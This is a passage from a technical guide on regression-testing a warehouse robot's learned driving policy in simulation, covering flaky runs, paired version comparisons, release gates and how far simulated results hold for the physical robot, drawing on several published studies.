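If any contact while the aisle robot is moving counts as a failure, ending the run at first contact discards little useful information. But a tester who also wants to know whether the robot's load then falls on a second person needs the run to continue.

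In a first trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than 10 centimetres. A check with 100 runs would have a 74% chance of missing a deviation this rare. Chance and colleagues therefore argue for using the worst case instead of an average. However, their formula takes the largest standard deviation, which is a kind of average over all runs. If three runs in 1,000 are off by exactly 10 centimetres, this standard deviation is only 0.55 centimetres, which is within their tolerance. A tester should instead record the largest distance between any two runs at the same moment.

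This study had no driving software under test, so it measured only the simulator. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) added a learned driver that controls a car using a camera and a laser scanner. They ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA 0.9.10.1 and classed 40 (31.3%) as potentially flaky. At one junction, the car sometimes got through safely, sometimes collided with another car and sometimes got stuck.

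Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario towards that figure if the number of violations of any kind varied between runs, even from one collision to two. The figure is often quoted as a third of scenarios being flaky, but it doesn't mean that a third switched between pass and fail. In the scenario with the most varied results, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but CARLA's collision counter wrongly recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions.

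The follow-up study by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used CARLA 0.9.15 and found 96 flaky scenarios out of 220, or 43.6%. This doesn't show that CARLA got worse, because the scenarios and the driver version also changed. It also reports that the similarity between two runs fell below 10% on average within 12 seconds. The measure multiplies the similarities of all the sensor readings and actions up to that point, so small differences compound. After 12 seconds there are 480 of them, and if each pair is 99.5% similar, the product is 9%.

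MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, was much more repeatable, with no flaky scenarios among 200 in the first study and only 3 among 1,000 in the second. To get the first result, the researchers had to reset the simulator explicitly before each scenario, because it didn't start afresh when they followed its guidelines. MetaDrive's scenarios had no pedestrians and its driver used no camera, so these results are weak evidence of how repeatable a camera-based warehouse test would be.

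Developers' claims that a simulator is deterministic are a poor substitute for measuring whether it is. According to Osikowicz and colleagues, CARLA's developers claim improved determinism, particularly for traffic, and supply a few tests for it. In the follow-up study, however, repeated runs differed in all 220 CARLA scenarios, although the violations stayed the same in 124 of them. Chance and colleagues mention that the makers of rFpro, a commercial driving simulator, claim full determinism, but did not test that claim themselves.

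Runs in Gazebo, a simulator that many robot developers use, can vary too. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) used Gazebo to test the Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot steered by a neural network. They attribute the variation to Gazebo itself, changes in image-processing time, and message delays in the Robot Operating System (ROS), the software that connects the robot's programs.

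### Checking repeatability

A tester can measure the variation in her own set-up before she uses it to compare versions. Chance and colleagues propose a general method, and the following procedure adapts it to the warehouse robot:

1. Fix the build. Record the weights, the code, the simulator version, the settings and the type of computer.
2. Choose the scenarios. They should include some near the 2.1-metre limit and some that end in contact.
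3. Run each scenario repeatedly with the same seeds. Do this on an idle computer and again under the load expected in normal testing.
4. Save the sensor readings, the robot's commands and everyone's true positions at fixed intervals of simulated time.
5. Compare the runs with a tolerance set in advance, and check whether the verdicts agree.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, which takes 25 hours if each run takes five minutes. These runs are enough to find frequent variation, but they can easily miss rare variation in a single scenario, because a deviation that occurs in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten.

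The tolerance should depend on the safety margin. In the grid's scenario at 2.2 metres and the highest speeds, the robot has just under 10 centimetres to spare, so a deviation of 1 centimetre is acceptable but 10 centimetres could reverse the verdict. The brake command in this scenario has to come in the same step in every run, because each step lasts 0.05 seconds and an extra delay of only 0.03 seconds is enough for the robot to hit the person.

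When two runs differ, the tester can locate the cause by finding the first difference. Osikowicz and colleagues compared sensor readings and actions in order. The cause is in the simulation if the readings differ first, and in the driving software if the action differs after identical readings. The paper's general rule reverses these two cases, but its definitions make the correct order clear. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs differed within the first three readings, which the researchers attribute to the way the scenario starts. Where the first reading matched, the first few simulated steps could also be responsible. The driving software's action differed first in nine of the 71 MetaDrive scenarios whose runs differed, so the tester shouldn't assume that a network with fixed weights always gives the same output.

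### How many runs a flaky failure needs

Even a small rate of false failures matters in a large set of tests. If each of the 405 scenarios fails falsely in 1% of runs, running the whole set once will produce about four false failures on average. The chance of getting none is 1.7%, so a rule that blocks a release after any failure would block nearly every version, including safe ones.

Repeating each failed scenario once and ignoring the failure if the second run passes hides real failures as well as false ones. It reduces the expected number of false failures from about four to 0.04. But if the robot really does hit the person in 10% of runs of one scenario, the repeat lowers the chance of detecting this from 10% to 1%, because both runs must fail.

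To find rare failures, the tester also has to repeat scenarios that passed. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is 0.9ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 29 runs, so she needs 29 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

| The failure occurs in | Runs needed for one scenario | Runs needed for all 405 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 5 | 2,025 |
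| 10% of runs | 29 | 11,745 |
| 5% of runs | 59 | 23,895 |
| 1% of runs | 299 | 121,095 |

At 20 seconds per run, 11,745 runs would take 65 hours on one simulator and about four hours on sixteen running at once. If all sixteen share one computer, the higher load may make the results vary more, so the repeatability check should also run sixteen at once.

Few teams will run every scenario 29 times, and the tester can reserve that many runs for scenarios with severe harm or small margins. The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. A fully deterministic simulator gives the same result whenever a scenario is rerun with the same seed, so the tester needs 29 different seeds.

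### Shortening a failing run

A failure that appears only sometimes, at the end of a long drive, is hard to debug. Delta debugging shortens a failing test by cutting parts away and checking whether the rest still fails. The original method runs each shortened test only once, which doesn't work if the same test can both pass and fail. Valle and colleagues therefore adapted it for flaky tests.

In one study, a rover has to follow three simulated circuits and fails if it leaves the track. To illustrate the method, the study uses a run with 20 recorded points in which the rover is off the track at the 17th. The program first discards the later points, because they can't have caused the failure. It then restarts the rover from the 9th point and next from the 13th, and the rover still leaves the track each time. From the 15th point the rover stays on, so the program goes back to the 14th. An engineer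 now has to examine four points instead of 17.

By default, the program runs each shortened test 30 times. It keeps the test if the rover fails about as often as before and in a similar way, as judged by two statistical tests. A faster version runs each shortened test once and continues if the rover has the same kind of failure. It does the 30 runs only if that single run passes or if a final shortened test still needs confirmation. Finding no statistical difference in 30 runs doesn't prove that the failures have the same cause, so an engineer should still compare a recording of the shortened test with one of the original.

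Valle and colleagues report that the shortened tests reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. With the faster version, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third. They suggest that a shorter run leaves less time for random differences to build up, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

A short test that begins in a bad position fails more often than the full test, which helps with debugging but overstates the risk. Suppose the rover gets into a bad position before a bend in 60% of full runs and leaves the track from there 95% of the time. The full test fails in 57% of runs, while a short test that begins in the bad position fails in 95%. Testers still need the full test because only it shows how often the rover gets into that position.

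The short tests also restore only part of the rover's state. The program places the rover at a recorded position and heading, but the recorded points in the illustration don't include its speed. For the warehouse robot, leaving out speed could remove the failure altogether, because a robot that starts from rest in front of the person doesn't need to brake.

### When to fix the seeds and when to vary them

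Fixed seeds are best for debugging and for tracing a change in results to its cause. If the old version passes with identical results every time and the new version fails with the same seeds on the same set-up, the change of version caused the difference. This doesn't show that the new version is worse overall, because the old one may have passed by only a centimetre and the new one may do better with most other seeds. The next section covers the statistics for such comparisons.

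Repeating a deterministic test with the same seed can't provide a failure rate. A robot that passes with seed 7 will pass every time with that seed, even if it would fail with ten of the next hundred seeds. To estimate the rate, the tester has to vary the seed, and the seed has to change something relevant, such as the sensor noise or how long a person pauses. The resulting rate applies only to the range of variation tested. If simulated people pause for up to one second but real workers often stop for three, the failure rate in the warehouse may be quite different.

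A repeatable pass also doesn't show that the robot is safe when conditions change slightly. A robot that stops 1 centimetre short of the person will do so in every rerun, but it will hit the person if they start 2 centimetres closer. So the tester still needs close variants of the test, like those she stores after a search, with small changes in starting distance, walking speed or brightness.

A team can run all 405 scenarios with fixed seeds after every software change, and run the most dangerous ones with 29 new seeds for each release candidate. The new seeds help detect overfitting, since developers who keep retraining until the fixed-seed runs pass may end up with a policy that handles those runs and little else. Each run's record should include its seeds so that an engineer can rerun any failure. The team then adds any seed that revealed a real failure to the fixed set.

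Testers should find out why a result varies before dismissing it as flaky. Valle and colleagues also tested software that decides which elevator answers each call. The simulator was deterministic, but the results varied because the software makes random choices. A warehouse robot's policy may likewise choose actions at random. If that causes the robot to hit the person in one run out of ten, the simulation has correctly shown how the robot behaves, and the test has found a dangerous fault.

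## Comparing a new model version with the old one

With repeatable runs, the tester can test the old and new versions on the same 405 concrete scenarios. She uses the same seeds for everything outside the robot's software, so a person steps out at the same point, at the same speed and in the same coat in both tests. She then makes a paired comparison, which means comparing the two results for each scenario instead of two overall scores.

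Suppose the company retrained the robot because the old version sometimes reacted late to people in the glare of an open loading door. The tester has also revised the grid. In 27 scenarios, the person used to appear too close for a robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds to stop, so she moved them further away. At the highest speeds, the person now appears at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0 or 4.0 metres, and a robot that always reacts in 0.3 seconds would pass all 405 scenarios. The comparison gives these results:

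| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 384 kept passes | 6 new failures |
| Old version fails | 8 fixed | 7 still failing |

The old version passes 390 scenarios and the new one 392. A team that looked only at these totals would see a small improvement and miss six scenarios in which the robot now hits a person it used to stop for.

In machine learning, a new failure is called a negative flip. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about images. Training the model further to decline unanswerable questions lowered its accuracy on 5,626 answerable ones by only 0.37 percentage points, but the model lost 62 correct answers and gained 41.

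The numbers can be much larger for robots. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks, each pair with the same starting state and seed. They compared one policy under two conditions, not two versions: in one run of each pair, something changed midway, such as the position of the object the robot was reaching for. A policy called MolmoAct2 completed 80.3% of the tasks without the change and 66.9% with it. This drop of 13.4 points was the net result of 1,336 tasks that it completed only without the change and 264 that it completed only with it.

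Another policy, SmolVLA, lost 11.0 points, the fewest of the fourteen policies tested. But it had completed only 26.1% of the tasks before the changes, and it failed more than half of those afterward. Testers should therefore also report new failures as a share of what the old version passed, which is 6 of 390 for the warehouse robot.

### What a p-value of 0.79 means

The exact McNemar test is the usual significance test for paired results. It ignores the 391 scenarios in which the versions agree and uses only the other 14. If neither version were better, each of the 14 would be equally likely to be a fix or a new failure. A split of 8 to 6 or a more uneven one would then occur 79% of the time, so p is about 0.79. The two extra passes are therefore no evidence that the new version is better.

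A high p-value doesn't show that the new version is as safe as the old one. If the new version fails in five situations that the old one handled and fixes none of the old one's failures, p is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A team that blocked only statistically significant deterioration would release the new version, even though the robot would hit people in those five situations.

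The test also assumes that the 14 differences are independent, which is doubtful if several have the same cause. It is useful for checking a claim that one version is better overall. An engineer still has to investigate all six new failures, whatever the p-value, because in a deterministic simulator the new version will hit the person every time under the same conditions.

### A delay of 0.2 seconds

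She should first look for what the failures have in common. In all six failures in this example, the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, the aisle is dim and the person wears a dark coat. The logs show that the new version brakes 0.5 seconds after the person appears, and the old one after 0.3 seconds.

| Person walks at | Person appears at | Old version needs | New version needs |
|---|---|---|---|
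| 0.8 m/s | 1.5 m | 1.47 m | 1.93 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 2.0 m | 1.79 m | 2.33 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 2.2 m | 1.79 m | 2.33 m |
| 1.6 m/s | 2.2 m | 2.11 m | 2.73 m |
| 1.6 m/s | 2.4 m | 2.11 m | 2.73 m |
| 1.6 m/s | 2.6 m | 2.11 m | 2.73 m |

In the scenario at 2.4 metres, the old version needs 2.1 metres to stop, so it stops with 0.3 metres to spare. The new version's delay adds 0.62 metres, at 0.31 metres for every 0.1 seconds, which raises the required distance to 2.7 metres. It hits the person while still moving at about 0.5 metres per second.

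The engineer then looks for the source of the delay. If the camera takes ten images per second and the new detector first reports the person two images later than the old one, the detector accounts for the full 0.2-second delay. Motion blur could be the reason. A camera needs longer exposures in dim light, which cause more blur, and retraining on bright images may have made the detector worse at recognising blurred people. She can check this by repeating the run with the simulated blur switched off.

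If both detectors report the person at the same moment, the delay arises after detection. Some policies plan several actions at once and carry them out before processing a new image. Zhang and colleagues call actions "stale" if the robot still executes them after the scene has changed. At 20 actions per second, four additional stale actions would also cause a delay of 0.2 seconds.

The delay also affects some of the 384 kept passes. When the person appears at 3.0 metres under the same conditions, both versions stop in time, but the distance to spare shrinks from 0.90 to 0.28 metres. Comparing these margins would reveal the slower reaction even if the grid had no scenario between 2.1 and 2.7 metres.

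Retraining with blurred images might remove the delay. Slowing the robot to 1.0 metres per second in dim aisles would let it pass all six scenarios, because it would then need at most 2.0 metres even with the slower reaction. Either change creates another version, which has to go through the whole comparison again.

### Rules for a release gate

A release gate is a set of rules that a new version must satisfy before it can replace the old one. The team should write them before it sees the results. For the warehouse robot, they might be:

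1. No new failures for hazards that could seriously injure or kill someone.
2. At most two new failures for minor hazards, such as scraping a pallet, each with an explanation.
3. At least 29 runs per version, with the same set of seeds for both, for any scenario whose result varies.
4. At least 98% of deliveries completed in the scenarios where nobody steps out.
5. A written waiver for every exception.

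Under the first rule, the eight fixes can't make up for the six new failures, because better braking near the loading door doesn't protect a person in a dim aisle. The seven scenarios that fail in both versions also need a decision, because a comparison with the old version can't show that those failures are acceptable.

The third rule is necessary because one run of each version is weak evidence when a scenario is flaky. If both versions independently hit the person in 10% of runs, a pair of runs will look like a new failure 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1) and like a fix equally often. Among 20 such scenarios, the tester would expect about two false new failures. Repeating the runs would show that the two versions fail at similar rates and that both are dangerous.

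The tolerance of two new failures is about 0.5% of the 405 stored scenarios. Zhang similarly limits lost correct answers to either zero or 0.5%. Meeting a limit of zero on one set of data doesn't guarantee meeting it on another. For two other models, Zhang chose settings that lost no correct answers on the data used to select them but lost two and four on the evaluation data. Likewise, a robot with no new failures in the 405 stored scenarios may still have some in other scenarios.

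Small regressions that fall within the tolerance can also add up. If each of four updates makes the robot react 0.05 seconds later, every comparison with the previous version may look harmless, but the total added delay is 0.2 seconds. The tester should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the first version the company released.

A waiver should record the scenario and its hazard, the cause of the failure, what protects people in the meantime, who approved the waiver, and the one version it applies to. For example, a manager might accept a new failure at 2.2 metres because the warehouse has closed dim aisles to pedestrians. If the aisles reopen or the robot gets another model, someone has to decide again whether to accept the failure.

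### Promotion and rollback without a human decision

A server can apply some of these rules automatically. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, tested such a system on a simulated two-armed robot that inserts a peg into a hole. After each round of training, the system ran the current and candidate versions for 30 episodes each. It promoted the candidate only if the candidate's average reward was no more than 10% below the current version's.

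To test the gate, the researchers damaged three candidates in each of four training runs by adding random noise to their weights. The gate rejected all twelve. The researchers caution that this result was nearly guaranteed because they chose enough noise to push performance well past the threshold. The damaged candidates scored 16.0% to 36.4% worse, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the gate would catch a subtler fault.

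It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates on average, with rates of 0%, 0%, 40% and 50% in the four training runs. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a policy worse.

The researchers also tested rollback, in which the system promotes every candidate and restores the previous version if performance falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught nine of the twelve damaged versions and missed all three in one training run. In a separate test with less noise, average performance fell by no more than 12.7%, so rollback never triggered. Moderate damage can therefore stay in use indefinitely.

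For the warehouse robot, rollback is useful only as a backup safeguard, because the faulty version has to drive among people before the system can detect a problem. The old version must also still suit the warehouse. If the company has installed new shelves since last year, restoring last year's version may not make the robot as safe as it was then.

An average is also the wrong measure for rare injuries. With one point per passed scenario, the six new failures lower the new version's score by only 1.5%, even if it fixes none of the old failures. A gate that allows a 10% drop would promote the new version.

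The same paper gives a good reason for the fourth rule above. The researchers built a shield that blocked unsafe actions. On five of six tasks, it reduced safety violations by at least 98%, but it did so by discarding 98% to 100% of the robot's actions, so the robot barely moved. Their original evaluation missed this because it recorded violations but not completed tasks.

### Stopping early when runs are expensive

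Each run in a detailed simulator can take many minutes, so stopping once the answer is clear saves time. For severe hazards, the tester can run the most dangerous scenarios first and stop at the first confirmed new failure, since that is enough to block the version under the first rule. She may want to finish the set later to see what else needs repair.

For minor hazards with a tolerance, a tester who wants to stop early needs a statistical method designed for repeated checks. If she repeats an ordinary significance test after every few runs and stops once p falls below 0.05, ten checks can raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to almost 20%.

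The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this. Suppose the team accepts unnecessary emergency stops in 1% of runs but not in 10%. The tester keeps a running number that shows how much better a rate of 10% explains the results so far than a rate of 1%. It starts at 1 and changes after each run:

- After a run without an unnecessary stop, she divides it by 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90).
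- After a run with one, she multiplies it by 10 (0.10 ÷ 0.01).
- If it reaches 19, she rejects the version. If it falls to 1/19, she accepts it. In between, she continues.

These limits keep the risk of either mistake to about 5%. A version with no unnecessary stops passes after 31 runs, and a version that stops unnecessarily twice in its first 19 runs fails. If a version stops unnecessarily once in the first 31 runs, it needs at least 57 runs in total to pass. The method saves the most runs on bad versions. A version that stops unnecessarily in 30% of runs has an 85% chance of failing within the first ten. At ten minutes per run, those ten runs take less than two hours, while accepting a good version takes at least five.

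### Choosing which tests to repeat

Another way to save time is to run only the tests that a change could affect. Ordinary software tools select these tests by checking which code changed, but retraining changes the weights, not the code. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, tried this kind of selection on 48 updates. Selection based on the code alone chose no tests, and selection based on both the code and the weight files chose all of them.

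Their robot also inserts a peg into a hole with two arms, using four learned modules in turn (reach, grasp, lift and place). The researchers trained each module four times with different random seeds. An update replaced one module with another version. The robot attempted the task 100 times before and after the update, from the same starting states.

One of the four reach modules was far better than the others. Substituting it for a weaker module raised the success rate by 46 to 55 percentage points, and replacing it with a weaker one lowered the rate by 31 to 59 points. These gains and losses largely cancelled out across all the swaps, so a test of the average change found no significant effect (p = 0.90).

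The researchers proposed a lightweight first check in which one module controls the robot for the whole task. They test each module this way once and can reuse its score for every later update. If the old and new modules' scores differ by at least 10 points, their hybrid method uses the check's result. Otherwise, it runs the full test with all four modules.

The hybrid method made the right decision on 39 of the 48 updates (81.25%) while running half of the full tests. Always running the full test was right on only 36, because the full test accepted drops of up to 5 points, while the researchers counted any drop, and even a tie, as a regression. The difference of three updates was also not statistically significant. With 30 attempts per test instead of 100, always running the full test did better, making the right decision on 85.4% of updates against 75.0% for the hybrid.

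For safety, the number of missed regressions matters more. The hybrid method missed nine of the 24. The study measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether it could hurt anyone, and the detailed comparison of methods is based mainly on this one task.

As a quick first check for the warehouse robot, the tester could run the new detector alone on recorded images. If it misses many more people than the old one did, she can reject the version without running the 405 scenarios. If it scores well, she should still run the scenarios for severe hazards, because replaying recorded images can't reveal a collision.

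### How ANYbotics compared its navigation software

In the most detailed industrial example, Khatiri and colleagues worked with ANYbotics to compare two experimental navigation algorithms, A and the newer B, on tests from Surrealist, the search program mentioned earlier. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes how Surrealist works.

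Surrealist starts from a simple test written by an engineer, such as a 10-metre route between two boxes. It can move, resize or rotate an obstacle, or change the robot's starting position. A layout scores higher the closer the robot comes to an obstacle. Surrealist picks one kind of change and tries it in both directions, for example by moving a box half a metre to the left and to the right. If the score improves, it keeps the better layout and continues from there. It doubles the step size after several improvements in the same direction and halves the step size if neither direction helps. Once it has used up the runs allotted to that kind of change, it moves on to the next.

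Surrealist generated 429 tests against A from five starting layouts. The researchers ran the same tests on B and then generated another 422 against B. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the robot reached its goal and, after the slash, the percentage in which its collision protection stopped it near an obstacle.

| Starting layout | A on tests built against A | B on tests built against A | B on tests built against B |
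|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes side by side | 39.2 / 40.5 | 81.1 / 5.4 | 72.5 / 12.2 |
| Two offset boxes | 42.1 / 44.9 | 69.2 / 0.0 | 89.8 / 8.3 |
| Straight corridor | 37.5 / 39.8 | 75.0 / 12.5 | 64.7 / 11.8 |
| Two cylinders | 75.0 / 23.2 | 98.3 / 1.8 | 76.3 / 22.0 |
| L-shaped corridor | 23.1 / 52.9 | 48.1 / 16.4 | 34.8 / 5.6 |
| All tests | 40.3 / 42.2 | 71.2 / 7.7 | 68.3 / 11.1 |

Model A had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. It either went in too close to an obstacle and triggered a safety stop, or did not enter and ran out of time looking for another route. Model B succeeded far more often and triggered far fewer safety stops.

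However, the share of tests in which the robot neither reached its goal nor triggered a safety stop rose from 17.5% for A to 21.1% for B. Most of these were probably timeouts, the only other outcome the study defines. For an inspection robot among fixed obstacles, a timeout is clearly better than a near collision, but a robot that times out in a doorway could block someone's way out.

The study reports only totals, so readers can't tell how many tests B failed that A had passed. A passed about 173 of the 429 tests and B about 305, so the number could be anywhere from zero to about 124. ANYbotics could count these failures from its own records, because both algorithms ran the same tests.

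While the company used Surrealist for six months, engineers found two new types of failure in field tests of the current release. The first author generated simulated tests to reproduce these failures and check possible solutions. The quantitative results of this phase are confidential, so the published evidence comes from a survey of eight engineers.

All eight participants considered Surrealist useful for comparing algorithms, with an average rating of 4.6 out of 5, and all chose regression testing as one of its main uses. All also rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. Half found its tests harder than their usual manual ones. One engineer would not release new navigation algorithms without first testing them with Surrealist. Others asked for confidence intervals on the success rates and a way to view two runs side by side.

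The survey is good evidence that the tool was useful at ANYbotics, but weaker evidence that it made the robots safer. Only three of the eight participants had used the tool. The other five knew it from presentations and discussions, and all eight watched a 14-minute video about the project before answering.

The tests were too slow, with 400 taking more than four hours. MazraehKhatiri describes a later version that runs many simulated robots in parallel on a graphics processor and finishes in under ten minutes. This version tests newly trained models before engineers add them to the robot's full software, so engineers can use it to reject a poor model early, but it can't replace the slower tests.

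The faster version repeats each test and reports both the average collision rate and the share of tests with at least one collision. Suppose 400 tests run ten times each, and 20 of them have one collision each. The average collision rate is only 0.5%, but 5% of the tests have a collision, so there are 20 situations to investigate.

### Tests tuned to the old version's weaknesses

The 429 tests favoured B because the search had built them against A. With the offset boxes, B never triggered a safety stop in those tests, but did so in 8.3% of the tests built against B. A tester who had only the tests built against A might have concluded that B had no problem there. With the cylinders, B's success rate fell from 98.3% in the tests built against A to 76.3% in those built against B.

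Chance can add to this bias. Suppose the old version fails a scenario in half of its runs, and the search keeps the scenario because it saw one of those failures. If the tester reruns the scenario, the old version has a 50% chance of passing. She should therefore run the old version again alongside the new one instead of reusing the result from the search.

The tests from the search against B weren't harder in every respect. B's overall success rate on them was only 2.9 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance, and B succeeded more often than before among the offset boxes. A search that rewards closeness to obstacles doesn't necessarily find the layouts where the robot gets stuck.

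Khatiri and colleagues did not run A on the tests built against B, though new failures would be easiest to find there. If B fails a test that A passes, B has lost an ability that A had. For the warehouse robot, the tester should run both versions on three sets of scenarios: those found by searching against the old version, those found by a new search against the new version, and the grid, which she didn't tune to either version.

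### Tests that no longer test anything

A stored scenario can also keep passing because the dangerous situation no longer occurs in it. *How AI helps Keeping Scenario Tests Aligned With Their True Purpose*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells test software for self-driving cars, gives an example. In the original recording, a car travels at 60 km/h and another merges about 10 metres ahead of it. After an update, the first car drives at 80 km/h and has already passed the other when it changes lanes. The test passes, but it no longer shows how the new version handles a car merging in front.

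In the aisle, too, a retrained robot might take a wider path around shelf ends, so it sees the person at 3.5 metres instead of 2.4 and stops easily. The wider path may be an improvement, but the run no longer tests whether the robot can handle a person who appears at 2.4 metres, for example when a pallet forces it to drive close to the shelf.

Testers can guard against this by storing conditions that show whether the scenario worked as intended. For the run at 2.4 metres, the person should become visible between 2.3 and 2.5 metres away while the robot drives at 1.4 metres per second or more. Testers record a run that doesn't meet these conditions as "not exercised". If 40 of the new version's 392 passes were not exercised, only 352 count as evidence, and testers should adjust the other 40 runs until the person appears at the intended distance again.

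Zhang and colleagues similarly counted how often the robot reached the point where the scene changed and then received a new image, which happened in 87.7% to 96.6% of runs, depending on the policy. They also replayed exactly the same actions up to that point in both runs of a pair. A tester comparing two versions could similarly let the old version drive until the person appears, then hand control to the version under test. This makes the encounters identical but hides any difference in how the versions approach the shelf, so the tester also needs runs in which each version drives the whole way.

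According to Foretellix, written conditions become hard to manage in complex scenarios, and reviewing every run by hand takes too long. Placing the other vehicle relative to the robot's car helps in scenarios engineers write themselves but is hard to apply to recorded traffic. The company is developing an AI tool that checks whether a run achieved the test's purpose, based on a plain-language description of that purpose. The post reports no error rates. For the aisle, a simple rule is more reliable and easier to check, because a distance and a speed describe the purpose well.

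### Training on the test scenarios

When the tester reports the six new failures, adding those scenes to the training data is a sensible way to repair the robot. The team then needs different scenarios to check the repair.

Zhang keeps separate data for training, for choosing settings and for the final evaluation. All questions about related images go into the same group, so the evaluation contains no near-copies of questions used earlier. Scenarios need to be grouped in the same way, because a scene with a dark coat at 2.45 metres is not an independent test if the training data includes one with the same coat and shelf at 2.4 metres. The team could reserve whole aisles, types of clothing or kinds of movement for the final comparison.

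Even reserved scenarios lose their value if the team uses them too often. Suppose a version fails in 5% of situations. It has a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 independent scenarios in the final test. But if the team retrains ten times without lowering the failure rate and tests each result, the chance that at least one version passes is about 38%. The team should therefore record every attempt, including the failed ones, and test the version it wants to release on scenarios that played no part in choosing it.

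## How far simulated results hold for the physical robot

In the last section's example, the new version passed 392 scenarios, all in a simulated aisle. The real floor may be dustier, the camera images noisier and the people less predictable. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the robot's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world. Testers can't close it completely, but they can measure parts of it and use a limited number of physical trials to find out which simulated results to trust.

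### Where the differences come from

| Part of the gap | Example in the aisle | Hazards it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor images and noise | Real images contain glare, dust and motion blur | Collisions after a late or missed detection |
| Contact and friction | The wheels slip on dusty concrete | Collisions after a long stop, falling loads, crushing |
| Timing | The robot's computer is slower than the test server | Collisions with people who appear at close range |
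| Wear | The brakes are worn and the lens is scratched | The same hazards, but only on older robots |
| Human behaviour | A worker speeds up to get past the robot | Collisions that depend on how the person reacts |

A small error in one part of the simulation can change a verdict. Suppose the simulated robot brakes at 3 metres per second squared, but the real one manages only 2.5 on a dusty floor. At the highest speeds, the required distance rises from 2.1 to 2.3 metres. The simulated robot would then pass the scenario with a person 2.2 metres away, but the physical robot would hit the person.

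The tester can check some parts of the simulation separately, without anyone near the robot. She can brake from full speed on the real floor and measure the stopping distance, which should be about 0.38 metres if the simulator is right and 0.45 metres if the floor is as slippery as in this example. She can also place a dummy in a dim coat at known distances and compare the distance at which the detector first reports it in real and simulated images.

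Wear and human behaviour are harder to check, because an ordinary physical trial can miss them too. A trial on a new robot won't show the effects of worn brakes, so the tester should include the oldest robot in the fleet. A dummy doesn't react as a person would, so she also has to watch how people move at shelf ends and widen the simulated ranges if necessary.

### Why a correct ranking can hide a wrong rate

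If the simulated floor has too much grip, both model versions will fail less often in simulation than on the physical robot. Suppose they fail in 1% and 2% of simulated runs but in 3% and 6% of physical ones. The simulator ranks the versions correctly, so it is good enough for choosing between them, but it understates each version's failure rate by a factor of three.

Other errors affect one version more than the other. In the last section, motion blur may have made the retrained detector slower. In that case, if the simulator had rendered no blur, both versions would have braked after 0.3 seconds and the six new failures would not have appeared. The comparison would have been wrong even though both versions ran in the same simulator with the same seeds.

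*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in SIMPLER, its set of simulated scenes for testing robot arms. A policy called Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its default surface colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one set of colours matched to the real arm. RT-1-X, a policy trained on the same data set, was less sensitive. When the researchers covered the physical arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's. A tester using the default colours would have underrated Octo-Base because of a flaw in the simulator.

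### Correlation, ranking errors and agreement

The most common measure of agreement between simulated and real success rates is the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 when the two lie exactly on a rising straight line. A constant error does not change r. If three versions succeed in 70%, 80% and 90% of physical trials and in 78%, 88% and 98% of simulated ones, r is 1, yet the best version fails in 2% of simulated trials and 10% of physical ones. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robot policies, also uses the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success, which is 8 percentage points in this example. Errors of opposite sign cancel in this average, so it would be zero if the simulated rate were 8 points too high for one version and 8 points too low for another.

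*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that correlation is also unreliable for versions of similar quality. Successive versions of one robot are often similar in quality. Correlation is even less reliable when there are few data points. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that learn partly from human demonstrations, calculates its correlations from 16 combinations of method and task. With 16 independent points and a measured r of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 0.93.

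Spearman correlation compares only the order of the policies. It treats a swap between two nearly equal policies like a swap between a good and a bad one, so Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, they take the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so lower is better. Suppose three policies succeed in 94%, 92% and 80% of physical trials. If the simulator swaps the first two, the MMRV is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.013. If it swaps the last two, the MMRV is (0 + 0.12 + 0.12) ÷ 3 = 0.08.

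None of these measures shows whether the simulated and physical robots fail in the same situations. To find out, the tester has to pair each simulated trial with a physical trial that has the same starting positions and the same movements of the person. But the share of pairs with the same outcome is misleading when failures are rare. If the physical robot fails in 6% of trials, a simulated robot that never fails will have the same outcome in 94% of pairs. It is more useful to count how many of the physical failures also occurred in simulation.

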